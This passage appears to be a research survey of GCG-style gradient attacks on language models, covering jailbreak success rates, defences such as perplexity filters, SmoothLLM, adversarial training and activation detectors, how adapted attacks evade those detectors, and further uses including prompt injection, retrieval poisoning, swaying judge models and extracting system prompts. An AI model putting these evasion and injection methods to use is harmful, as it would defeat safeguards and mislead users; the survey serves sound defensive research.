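| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Zephyr 7B |
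|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 21.5% | 83.0% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 0.1% | 47.5% | 83.4% |
| PAIR | 7.5% | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| TAP | 5.5% | 67.3% | 83.0% |
| AutoPrompt | 17.0% | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| AutoDAN | 0.5% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| GCG | 34.5% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

GCG had its clearest lead on Llama 2, the model that best resisted the other attacks. On Vicuna, AutoDAN did as well as GCG. Zephyr's developers had trained it for helpfulness, not safety, and it answered 83 per cent of the requests without any attack. GCG raised this to 90.5 per cent, a gain of only 7.5 points, so a success rate reported without a no-attack baseline can make an attack look much stronger than it is.

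Success rates depended as much on the requests as on the judge. HarmBench also has 100 contextual behaviours, which come with background text for the model to use, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B was 58 per cent on the contextual behaviours and 3 per cent on the copyright ones. For the copyright requests, a program checked whether the reply closely matched the protected text, so the attack counted as a failure if the model tried to comply but didn't remember the text.

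With universal suffixes, GCG scored 20.0 per cent on the standard behaviours for Llama 2 7B, close to the 19.5 per cent that Liu and colleagues measured.

### Newer models

Many recent papers still test old models. The five models that Eddoubi and colleagues attacked in 2026 all came out in 2023 or 2024. GPT-OSS-20B is a newer model that has been tested, and the 4.0 per cent success rate against it on AdvBench is one of the lowest published for a direct GCG attack.

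The low rate could mean that reasoning helps a model refuse, but it could also come from stronger safety training or the small search. *Claudini* gives a reason to suspect the search, because the best existing method there made the related model GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B print a chosen harmless word 48 per cent of the time.

Attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons before answering, succeeded three times as often on coding requests as on AdvBench requests. The researchers suggest that the model checks its own answer for harm while reasoning, and that harmful intent is harder to recognise in code. The coding requests may also have been less blunt than AdvBench's. If so, models without reasoning should show the same pattern. Llama-3.2-1B did, but Qwen2.5-0.5B hardly did.

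A recent release date alone doesn't seem to make a model resistant. Faster-GCG's success rate averaged 78.1 per cent on five models, the newest released in February 2026. If two of them had been as resistant as GPT-OSS-20B, the average couldn't have exceeded 62 per cent.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps. It can fill them in any order and uses the text on both sides of each blank. GCG's target loss doesn't apply directly to such a model, because the loss multiplies the probabilities of each token given only the tokens before it.

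Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, estimated the loss by random masking on LLaDA, an open diffusion model. Each sample masks every target token with probability m and computes

−(1/m) · Σ log p(masked token | visible text)

where the sum covers only the masked tokens. The loss is the average over many samples with different values of m. Suppose the target has four tokens, m is 0.5, and two tokens happen to be masked. If the model gives each of them a probability of 0.5, the sample is 2 · (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 2.8, the same as the ordinary loss for four tokens at 0.5 each. Dividing by m thus compensates for the tokens left visible.

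Each sample requires a run of the model, and LLaDA's developers recommend 128 samples, taken here for each candidate. A step with 512 candidates would then take about 65,000 runs instead of 512. Neyroud and Corley had only enough compute for 60 steps of 32 candidates in their main suffix attack, less than 1 per cent of the usual number of candidates tested. On 50 AdvBench requests, the suffix attacks largely failed, and the model often produced nonsense rather than a refusal.

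The search succeeded more often when it could replace words in the request itself, but this can change what is being asked. If "bake bread" becomes "bake lamp", a willing answer doesn't show that the model would explain how to bake bread. The loss was also a poor predictor of success. In one example with ten versions of a request, the only successful one had the third-worst loss.

These results provide little evidence about the safety training of diffusion models, since the experiment used LLaDA's base version, which was not fine-tuned to follow instructions. Neyroud and Corley also tried the instruction-tuned version, where the attacks overwhelmingly failed, but left it out of the final experiment because it took too much compute.

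Xie and colleagues attacked the instruction-tuned version with a loss that takes less compute. They masked the whole reply, ran the model once and used the probabilities of the target tokens at their positions. They also made the search go through the suffix from left to right, making the best swap at each position before moving on, much as ARCA does. This allows many swaps in one round.

On 100 AdvBench requests, the attack on LLaDA succeeded 33 per cent of the time when the target was an agreeable phrase at the start of the reply. It succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the target was a phrase such as "The next step is" at the thirtieth token. Xie and colleagues don't name the judge for this test, but the loss also stayed high for the later target. They attribute this to LLaDA filling in its replies mostly from left to right, although it could start anywhere, which leaves a suffix little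 control over the middle.

*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) avoids the problem of order by forcing a newer version, LLaDA-1.5, to write strictly from left to right. GCG then succeeded on 16 per cent of JailbreakBench requests. The paper compares this with about 50 per cent for Llama-3-8B, a figure taken from another paper, and suggests that diffusion models may resist GCG better. That conclusion depends on the choice of baseline. Huang, Boreiko, Zhu and Geisler, each with colleagues, measured GCG's success rate on Llama 3 at 2, 9, 13 and 35 per cent respectively, and LLaDA-1.5 would look more vulnerable against any of the first three figures. A fair test would run the same attack on both kinds of model with the same requests, compute and judge.

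### Models with closed weights

None of these studies ran a gradient attack on a leading closed model, because only the developer has the weights. Outsiders can only optimise suffixes on open models and test whether they transfer to closed ones. Mazeika and colleagues did this for eight closed models. On the standard behaviours, transferred suffixes raised the success rate from 7 to 21 per cent on GPT-4 Turbo, from 10 to 14 per cent on an earlier GPT-4, and from 0 to 1.2 per cent on Claude 2.

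Low rates like these are hard to interpret. Anthropic and Google ran filters around their models that Mazeika and colleagues couldn't switch off, so an attack may have failed because the model refused or because a filter blocked it.

Poor transfer also doesn't show that a direct attack would fail. In the transfer test by Eddoubi and colleagues, the success rate on Llama-2 was zero, although a direct attack succeeded on 40 per cent of requests. If the model's weights had been secret, outsiders couldn't have run the direct attack. A developer could settle the question for its own model by running GCG on the weights and publishing the success rate, compute budget and method of judging.

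## Defences and attacks adapted to them

Most of the success rates so far were measured on models protected only by their refusal training. A developer can also filter incoming messages, alter them before they reach the model, train the model on attacks, or monitor its activations. Each of these defences exploits some property of GCG suffixes, and an attacker can then search for prompts that lack that property.

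### Perplexity filters and fluent prompts

GCG suffixes look like noise, so a filter can block them by rejecting any message with high perplexity. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request, so the filter let through every request without a suffix.

They also tried a filter that checks each message ten tokens at a time, because an average over the whole message can hide a short run of improbable tokens. Suppose a message has 80 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, and 20 suffix tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The whole message has a perplexity of about 60, but any ten suffix tokens have a perplexity of 5,000.

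On five models, at most 1 per cent of the suffixes passed the plain filter, and none passed the ten-token version. But the plain filter also rejected 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, and the ten-token version rejected 9 per cent. If one message in 10,000 contained a suffix, the ten-token filter would flag nearly 900 harmless messages for every attack it caught. Jain and colleagues considered this unacceptable for a filter that drops messages, and suggested passing flagged messages to other defences.

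Jain and colleagues had GCG search for suffixes with both low perplexity and low target loss, but the two goals conflicted. As perplexity got more weight, the success rate fell until the suffixes worked no better than the requests alone. They attributed this to the weakness of existing text optimisers, which they warned could improve quickly.

In *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) presented a search whose prompts read like ordinary language. They compared it with GCG on 48 JailbreakBench requests, using a perplexity filter that would reject 10 per cent of ordinary user messages. They also tested the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 as a filter. The table gives success rates as scored by HarmBench's judge, with every blocked prompt counted as a failure.

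| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, either filter | Fluent search, no filter | Fluent search, perplexity filter | Fluent search, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 0.0% | 97.9% | 97.9% | 85.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 70.8% | 64.6% |

The perplexity filter caught all of GCG's successful prompts and none of the fluent ones. Llama Guard's detection rate can't be calculated the same way, because its figures come from separate searches.

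The table probably exaggerates how much stronger the fluent search is. Turbal and colleagues gave each attack one hour and ran the models at reduced numerical precision. At full precision, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from zero to 25 per cent. The main result still holds, which is that prompts can have both a low perplexity and a low target loss. The conflict that Jain and colleagues found between the two was therefore a limit of GCG's search. A perplexity filter still stops ordinary GCG and takes little computation, since the model already calculates the probabilities it needs when reading the message.

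### Altering the message

GCG suffixes are also brittle. The search optimises an exact sequence of tokens, and changing a single letter can change several of them. If "lamp" becomes "lanp", the tokeniser may split it into "lan" and "p".

Jain and colleagues tried to disrupt adversarial suffixes by having ChatGPT paraphrase each message before it reached the model. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

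| Model | No suffix | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

When ChatGPT paraphrased the prompts, it usually dropped the suffix and kept the request, so Vicuna and Guanaco went back to refusing about as often as they did without an attack. Paraphrasing helped Alpaca only slightly because Alpaca rarely refuses anything, and that small improvement came from ChatGPT refusing to reword some requests. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15 per cent. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can defeat this defence, but they expected the attack to be much harder if the paraphraser is secret.

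Retokenising, a milder change, keeps the wording but randomly splits tokens into smaller ones, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". It cut the attack's success rate from 79 to 52 per cent on Vicuna and from 95 to 52 per cent on Guanaco, but didn't reduce it on Falcon, another open model. It also raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6 to 11 per cent. Jain and colleagues suggest that models are worse at refusing requests split in unfamiliar ways.

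Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, used random changes to characters:

1. Make N copies of the message and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Run the model on every copy and check whether each reply is harmful.
3. Take a majority vote and return a reply from the winning side.

If each altered copy stops the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of the copies stop it is

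Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t)

where t runs from N/2 (rounded up) to N, and C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, this is 99.4 per cent if α is 0.8 but only 37 per cent if α is 0.4. The vote therefore works well only if the changes usually break the suffix.

Small character changes usually make GCG suffixes fail. Changing 10 per cent of a suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1 per cent. SmoothLLM has no way to locate the suffix, so it changes characters throughout each copy of the message. In a typical attack on Llama-2, the suffix made up 95 of the message's 168 characters, so changing 10 per cent of the message would alter about nine characters in the suffix. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, the attack's success rate fell from 98 per cent on Vicuna and 51 per cent on Llama-2 to below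 1 per cent on both.

SmoothLLM's changes to the prompt also make the model less accurate on ordinary questions, and each extra copy requires another run of the model. When Robey and colleagues altered 5 per cent of the characters in 20 copies, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent. *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) reports a larger loss of accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Llama-2 scored 27.1 per cent with SmoothLLM and 41.1 per cent with a perplexity filter.

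Robey and colleagues proposed a version that answers the original message if the vote finds no attack. On one test, it did as well as the undefended model. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random character changes with changes that preserve meaning.

In Robey and colleagues' own test, suffixes adapted to SmoothLLM worked no better than ordinary ones. But they had to optimise these suffixes on an approximation of the defence, because GCG can't compute a gradient through SmoothLLM's majority vote. Prompts that don't depend on exact characters are harder to disrupt. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language.

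### Training on attacks

Developers can also train a model to refuse requests that contain adversarial suffixes. This training needs thousands of attacks and each GCG run is slow, so Jain and colleagues used harmful prompts written by people instead. GCG still succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time, and stronger versions of the training made the model repeat the same word endlessly.

Mazeika and colleagues made GCG affordable in a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and improves them as the model learns:

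1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Run five steps of GCG on each against the current model.
3. Train the model on the updated prompts and put them back in the pool.

The training loss has three parts. If x is an attack prompt, t its target string and r a fixed refusal, the first two are

L_away = −log(1 − p(t | x))

L_toward = −log p(r | x)

L_away makes the target string less likely, and L_toward makes the refusal more likely. The third loss term trains the model on ordinary conversations so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. Every 50 rounds, the method resets a fifth of the attack pool to keep the attacks varied.

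In each of its 500 training rounds, R2D2 runs five GCG steps on each of eight attacks, for a total of 20,000 steps. Running each attack from scratch for 500 steps would take two million. Mazeika and colleagues estimate 20 minutes per attack, so those 4,000 attacks would take more than 1,300 hours on one graphics processor. The whole R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight.

GCG succeeded on 5.9 per cent of HarmBench's behaviours against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8 per cent against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Averaged over all the attacks, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat were more robust than the R2D2 model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, and a comparable model trained without R2D2 scored 6.5.

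GCG also failed to reach a low target loss on the R2D2 model, either because few working suffixes were left or because they had become harder to find. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) suggests the second explanation. In its harmless test case, the model must never write the word "purple". GCG could still find suffixes for adversarially trained models, but it needed a much larger search.

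Training against changes to embeddings, as in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), takes less computation because the attack can follow the gradient directly and doesn't have to test token swaps. By the earlier count of passes, ten gradient steps take 30 units of work, while R2D2's five GCG steps take more than 2,500 if each tests 512 suffixes. But the embeddings of real tokens can be far apart, so a model that withstands small changes to embeddings may still fail when an attacker swaps whole tokens.

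Circuit breakers, a defence published in 2024, train the model to divert harmful internal representations before they can produce an answer, so the defence does not depend on predicting the wording of an attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless reached a 100 per cent success rate on HarmBench against a model with circuit breakers.

### Detectors that read gradients and activations

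Gradient Cuff, the detector that Hu and colleagues proposed, measures how firmly the model accepts a message. If p(x) is the probability that the model refuses message x, its refusal loss is

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

The detector samples ten replies to a message and calculates the share that contain no refusal phrase. If this share is below 0.5, it rejects the message. Otherwise, it shifts the message's embeddings slightly in ten random directions, samples ten more replies for each shifted version, and estimates how steeply the share changes. It rejects messages with a steep slope, because Hu and colleagues found that the share changes faster around attacks than around ordinary questions.

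Part of this signal may come from the model's inconsistent replies to an attack. The method divides each change in φ by 0.02, so one extra refusal among ten replies registers as 0.1 / 0.02 = 5. A prompt that the model refuses three times in ten would therefore show a steep slope by chance alone, while a question that it always answers has a slope of 0.

With the threshold set for about 5 per cent false alarms, Gradient Cuff rejected 98.8 per cent of GCG prompts on Llama-2 and 89.2 per cent on Vicuna. It rejected 2.2 and 3.4 per cent of harmless test messages, respectively. Checking one message can require the model to generate 110 replies, although running them in parallel saves time. When Hu and colleagues adapted GCG to Gradient Cuff, the detection rates hardly changed, but adapting the PAIR attack lowered its detection rate on Vicuna from 69.4 to 35.6 per cent.

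Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested detectors on harmless messages that contain alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake. The detectors included HiddenDetect, which compares activations with a refusal direction; SelfDefend, which uses a language model to check each message; and their own detector, MTK.

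| Detector | GCG attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary messages | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |

SelfDefend caught nearly every attack but blocked more than half of the harmless messages that contained alarming words. Adding such messages to the detectors' training data mostly reduced false alarms, but several detectors then caught fewer attacks.

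Zhang and colleagues also adapted GCG to evade HiddenDetect and three other detectors that read activations or gradients. On average, the adapted attacks succeeded undetected 60 per cent of the time on Llama-2 and 88 per cent on Vicuna. The test did not include Gradient Cuff.

At each layer of the model, MTK compares a message's activation with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference messages, and records how highly the harmless ones rank among the nearest. Harmless messages tend to stay near other harmless messages in every layer, while attacks tend to start near harmful messages and move towards harmless ones in later layers. The best attack adapted to MTK succeeded undetected 17 per cent of the time on Llama-2 and 13 per cent on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues calculated these rates by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of attacks that MTK missed, which assumes that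 MTK catches successful and failed attacks equally often.

JBShield had a stronger record than most detectors before it was re-examined. It looks for two directions in the model's activations, one linked to harmful content and the other to jailbreaks, and flags a message only if both signals are high. Its developers tested it against modified versions of GCG and reported an attack success rate of 0 per cent on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) adapted GCG more effectively and succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time on average. A 0 per cent success rate in developers' own tests with adapted attacks can therefore simply mean that they didn't find an effective adaptation.

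Derya and Sunar built a replacement, RTV, that measures how closely activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions. This gives 15 numbers, x, for each message. RTV compares them with the average μ for known messages using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. Suppose two layers normally give similar readings, both near 0.1 for harmless messages and near 0.8 for harmful ones. A message with readings of 0.1 and 0.8 would stand out, although each reading is normal by itself. RTV checks for this kind of inconsistency, which Derya and Sunar found in attack prompts but not in plain harmless or harmful ones.

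The best attack by RTV's developers succeeded 7 per cent of the time and took 13 times as much computation. They suggest that an attacker's prompt has to suppress refusal and still look normal at every layer, and that these demands conflict. The results for RTV and MTK are promising but, like JBShield's, come from the developers' own attacks.

### Testing against a prepared attacker

Stopping unmodified GCG does not show that a defence would stop attacks adapted to it. Even success against unmodified GCG can depend on the search being small. In July 2026, *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* tested its defence with a random search and with ten rounds of GCG, a fiftieth of the original number. It excluded attacks that rewrite the request because its training and theory covered only added tokens. That is a fair limit for the experiment, but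 it means the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks in general.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences and found that attacks adapted to them succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. They argue that anyone proposing a defence should try as hard as possible to break it, and should release it in a form that others can easily attack.

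Researchers disagree about how much knowledge and computing power an attacker should have when a defence is tested. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that it is too strict to assume the attacker knows everything about a defence, because companies keep their filters and models secret. They also saw value in any defence that greatly increases the computation an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, as is usual in computer security. They consider a defence insecure if an attacker can break it in a day with a cluster of graphics processors.

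Higher costs probably deter casual users who want an answer to one question, but an attacker who can reuse the prompt would face even RTV's thirteenfold increase only once.

Nasr and colleagues also doubt that GCG is the right attack for these tests. They call gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text, such as having a language model propose and revise prompts. People often did better than automated search. On a selected set of defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded every time. That comparison favours the people, because a task counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Gradient searches have since improved, as *Claudini*'s results on hardened models showed. But GCG can't try a new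 argument or misdescribe the purpose of a request, as a person can, so a defence that withstands even a well-adapted GCG attack still needs testing by people.

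## Targets other than refusals

GCG's search procedure doesn't depend on refusals. To use it for another purpose, a researcher has to choose a loss with a gradient, a place for the changeable tokens, and a test of success. The table lists these choices for nine other uses. The first five are attacks, and the other four help people study or protect models.

| Use | What lowers the loss | Place of the changeable tokens | Test of success |
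|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding instructions in documents | The reply the model would give to the instruction alone | Around the instruction | The model carries out the instruction |
| Getting a passage retrieved | Similarity to many search queries | In the passage | The passage is among the top results |
| Swaying a judge model | A verdict for the attacker's answer | In that answer | The judge picks it |
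| Extracting a hidden prompt | The text of the prompt | In the user's message | The reply contains some or all of the prompt |
| Wasting computation | Disagreement between a large model and its helper | At the end of a document | Each run of the large model yields fewer tokens |
| Measuring memorisation | The exact text | The whole prompt | A prompt shorter than the text reproduces it |
| Identifying a model | A chosen number | After a request for a random number | Only this model gives the number |
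| Recovering a backdoor trigger | The planted behaviour | In many ordinary requests | The string works on new requests, but not on a clean model |
| Exciting an internal feature | A higher activation | Anywhere in a text | The measured activation |

### Instructions hidden in documents

Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso (2024), in *Neural Exec*, searched for prompt injection strings, which make a model obey an instruction planted in a document. They placed 15 changeable tokens before the instruction and 5 after it.

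An agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" wouldn't show whether the model was obeying the planted instruction or doing its original task. Pasquini and colleagues therefore gave the model the instruction by itself and used its reply as the target. For the instruction "Write a poem about bread", the target is the poem the model writes when asked directly. They gave more weight to the early target tokens. At each step they drew a new batch from about 50,000 instructions and a million possible surrounding prompts, so that the finished string would work with instructions and documents it hadn't been fitted to.

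One string per model was then tested on 100 new combinations, with a language model judging the replies. Across four open models, the planted instruction succeeded 91 per cent of the time on average, at least twice as often as with the best of 12 handwritten strings. This count includes replies in which the model also did its original task. Most of the instructions were ordinary tasks, so the result doesn't show how often a model would obey an instruction that it would refuse from a user.

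*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) extended the idea to agents by planting instructions in the documents that describe an agent's tools, which can lead the agent to choose a harmful one. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at RSAC used Neural Exec as one of two techniques to try to get past the safeguards on Apple's on-device model. Models with extra training against injected instructions can also fail, as *Claudini* found with Meta-SecAlign.

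### Passages built to be retrieved

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to a language model. A separate embedding model turns each query and each passage into a vector, and the search returns the k passages whose vectors are most similar to the query's. An attacker who can add to the collection may want one passage to appear in the results for many queries.

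Suppose similarity is the dot product. For n queries q₁ to qₙ and an added passage a, the average similarity is

(1/n) · Σ E(qᵢ) · E(a) = q̄ · E(a)

where E gives a text's vector and q̄ is the average of the query vectors. Raising the average similarity therefore amounts to moving the passage towards the centre of the group. If two queries have vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a passage vector of length 1 can score 0.95 with both. If the second query is at (0, 1) instead, the best equal score is 0.71, and other passages are more likely to rank higher. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023) accordingly sorts similar queries into groups and builds one passage for each group.

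*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) defines the usual success rate as the share of queries for which at least one added passage is in the top k results. This rate rises automatically with k and with the number of added passages, so rates from different papers are comparable only if both numbers are the same.

A high rank doesn't guarantee that the passage will change the answer. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested retrieval and answering together by adding ten passages to a collection made from the Harry Potter books and asking a chat system about the books. Its answers had been positive or neutral before, and many turned negative. The experiment also tested the same negative information without optimised tokens, to separate the effect of the tokens from that of the information.

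The two goals can conflict, because tokens that influence the answer may make a passage less similar to the query. *Joint-GCG* (2025) combines the gradients of the embedding model and the language model. Since the two models may use different tokenisers, it first translates the gradients into a shared vocabulary. With one added document per query, it changed answers more often than a search that used only the language model's gradient, and its documents also ranked higher. The paper separately reports results for queries on which the document failed before optimisation. This is a useful check, because a document that already works without optimised tokens provides no evidence about the search.

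### Text that sways a judge

Developers use language models as judges to rank chatbots, choose search results and label training data. In *Optimization-based Prompt Injection Attack to LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) presented JudgeDeceiver, which adds tokens to one answer so that the judge prefers it. The attacker knows the question and the judge's instructions but not the competing answers, so the search uses substitute answers written by a public language model.

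JudgeDeceiver searches for text that makes a language model acting as a judge pick a chosen answer. The target string is a verdict such as "Output (B) is the better one". Only the letter in this string depends on which answer wins, so a search could lower the ordinary target loss by making the judge more likely to use this wording without changing its choice. JudgeDeceiver therefore adds a second loss term for the letter alone, and a third that lowers the perplexity of the added text.

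The attacker also doesn't know where the answer will appear in the list. If it were always second during the search, the added tokens might simply teach the judge to write "B", which would help a competitor whenever the order changed. The search avoids this by moving the answer and changing the target to match. With two answers, the main loss would be

½ · [ −log p("A" wins | answer first) − log p("B" wins | answer second) ]

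A string that always produces "B" does badly on the first term.

Shi and colleagues found that JudgeDeceiver worked better than handwritten injections and adapted jailbreaks. They also demonstrated it on search, tool selection and training-data labelling, where a false verdict could influence a later model. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) used ordinary GCG to add a suffix to one of two answers. The attack on the final decision succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on two small judge models of about 3 billion parameters each. That could badly distort a ranking, but larger judges might be more resistant.

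### Extracting hidden prompts

System prompts often contain instructions that a company wants to keep secret. A leak can do more than reveal trade secrets. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a case in which attackers could use leaked instructions to misuse a coding agent's tools and obtain confidential files.

When the attack aims to extract a hidden system prompt, the target string would be the prompt itself, which the attacker doesn't have. *PLeak* (2024) instead uses a collection of other system prompts and a model whose weights are available. It searches for one message that makes this model repeat whichever prompt it has been given, then sends that message to the real application. Because the same message is used for every prompt, it can't contain the text to be recovered and has to make the model generally tend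 to repeat earlier text. PLeak recovered prompts more successfully than handwritten messages and adapted jailbreaks did, including from real applications.

### Inputs that waste computation

An attacker can also try to make a model slower, for example by making its replies longer. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) instead made each token take longer to generate by attacking speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up language models.

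In speculative decoding, a fast helper called the drafter proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run. It keeps the proposals up to the first one it rejects and then adds one token of its own. If αᵢ is the chance that it accepts proposal i after accepting all the earlier ones, the expected number of accepted proposals is

α₁ + α₁α₂ + α₁α₂α₃ + …

If each of three proposals has a 0.8 chance of acceptance, the sum is 1.95, so each run yields 2.95 tokens on average. Lowering the first chance to 0.4 cuts that average to 1.98, while lowering only the third to 0.4 cuts it to 2.70, so early rejections help the attack most.

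Acceptance is often a yes-or-no event with no useful gradient, so Jones and colleagues replaced each αᵢ with a smooth quantity. Their main version, Speedbump-P, uses the large model's probability for the proposed tokens. The other, Speedbump-D, uses the overlap between the two models' predictions. If the large model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" 0.4, and the drafter gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

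There is a further difficulty, because changing a suffix token can change the whole reply and with it every later proposal. Generating a new reply for each candidate would take far too much computation. The search instead uses a frozen rollout:

1. Generate a reply with the current suffix, and record the proposals and the text before each one.
2. Hold that record fixed while computing the gradient and testing 128 single-token swaps.
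3. Adopt the best swap only if it improves the score, then generate a new reply for the next step.

The scores are approximate because the new suffix might have produced a different reply. Jones and colleagues therefore measured the actual number of tokens per run on separate prompts every ten steps and kept the suffix that did best on this measure.

They also discarded any suffix whose tokens changed when converted to text and back. They ran this check with the suffix inside the training prompts, and required its first token to begin with a space so that it couldn't merge with the preceding word.

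Each search optimised one 20-token suffix for one task and drafting method over 400 steps, and was repeated three times. The table shows the average reductions for Speedbump-P on Vicuna-13B with seven drafting methods.

| Task | Tokens per run | Speed gain from drafting | Quality of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −18.5% | −18.0% | −39.1% |
| Python programming | −10.1% | −12.2% | −8.3% |
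| News summaries | −42.6% | −36.8% | −47.7% |

In the strongest case, the drafting method EAGLE-3 fell from 5.68 to 1.77 tokens per run of the large model on news summaries, so the large model had to run 3.2 times as often. When the model sampled its replies at random, the same method became slightly slower than using no drafter. The programming result is weaker because several of the optimised suffixes there had no more effect than random ones.

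Most of the slowdown came with worse replies, which makes the attack easier to notice. Jones and colleagues tried adding a penalty for changing the large model's predictions. For most versions of the attack, this restored 70 to 93 per cent of the lost accuracy on mathematics but removed 66 to 95 per cent of the slowdown. Their tests processed one request at a time. Commercial systems process many together, which reduces the benefit of drafting but could let one slow request affect other users.

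### Measuring memorisation

The same search can help to settle whether a model has memorised a text. Asking the model to continue the text is an unreliable test, because a developer can train it to decline. Finding any prompt that produces the text is too easy, because the prompt could simply contain it. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a measure based on the shortest prompt that works:

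compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt

If a 6-token prompt reproduces a 24-token quotation exactly, the ratio is 4. They counted a training text as memorised if the ratio was above 1. To look for the shortest prompt, their method runs GCG repeatedly:

1. Start with five random tokens and search for up to 200 steps.
2. If the model reproduces the text, start again with one token fewer.
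3. If it doesn't, start again with five tokens more and allow 20 per cent more steps.

Almost half of a set of famous quotations counted as memorised on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with public training data, as did some Wikipedia sentences. Schwarzschild and colleagues found no short prompt that produced any of 100 random token strings, or news sentences published after the model's training.

The random strings are a weak check, because any model would almost certainly have passed it. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about Vⁿ⁻¹ prompts shorter than n tokens but Vⁿ possible strings of n tokens, so a shorter prompt can exist for at most about one string in V. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is one in 50,000. The news sentences are better evidence, because models predict ordinary prose much better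 than random tokens.

The measure also showed that some attempts to make models forget training data were weak. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a small model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget 5 per cent of them. After 16 steps of this second round of training, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts still made it reproduce a considerable share of them.

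A high ratio doesn't always mean memorisation, since a short request to count to 1,000 also produces a very long output. Schwarzschild and colleagues excluded such cases. A low ratio is harder to interpret, because GCG may have missed a shorter prompt. When the researchers repeated the tests with a random search, it found slightly longer prompts but gave the same overall pattern. The method can therefore provide good evidence that a model has memorised a text, but not that it hasn't.

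### Identifying a model

*TRAP* (Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues, 2024) uses GCG to help a company check whether an application is running its model without permission. Asking the application which model it runs is unreliable, since some models give the wrong name and a system prompt can supply a false one. The TRAP prompt instead asks for a random number and ends with a GCG suffix that makes the company's model give a number chosen in advance.

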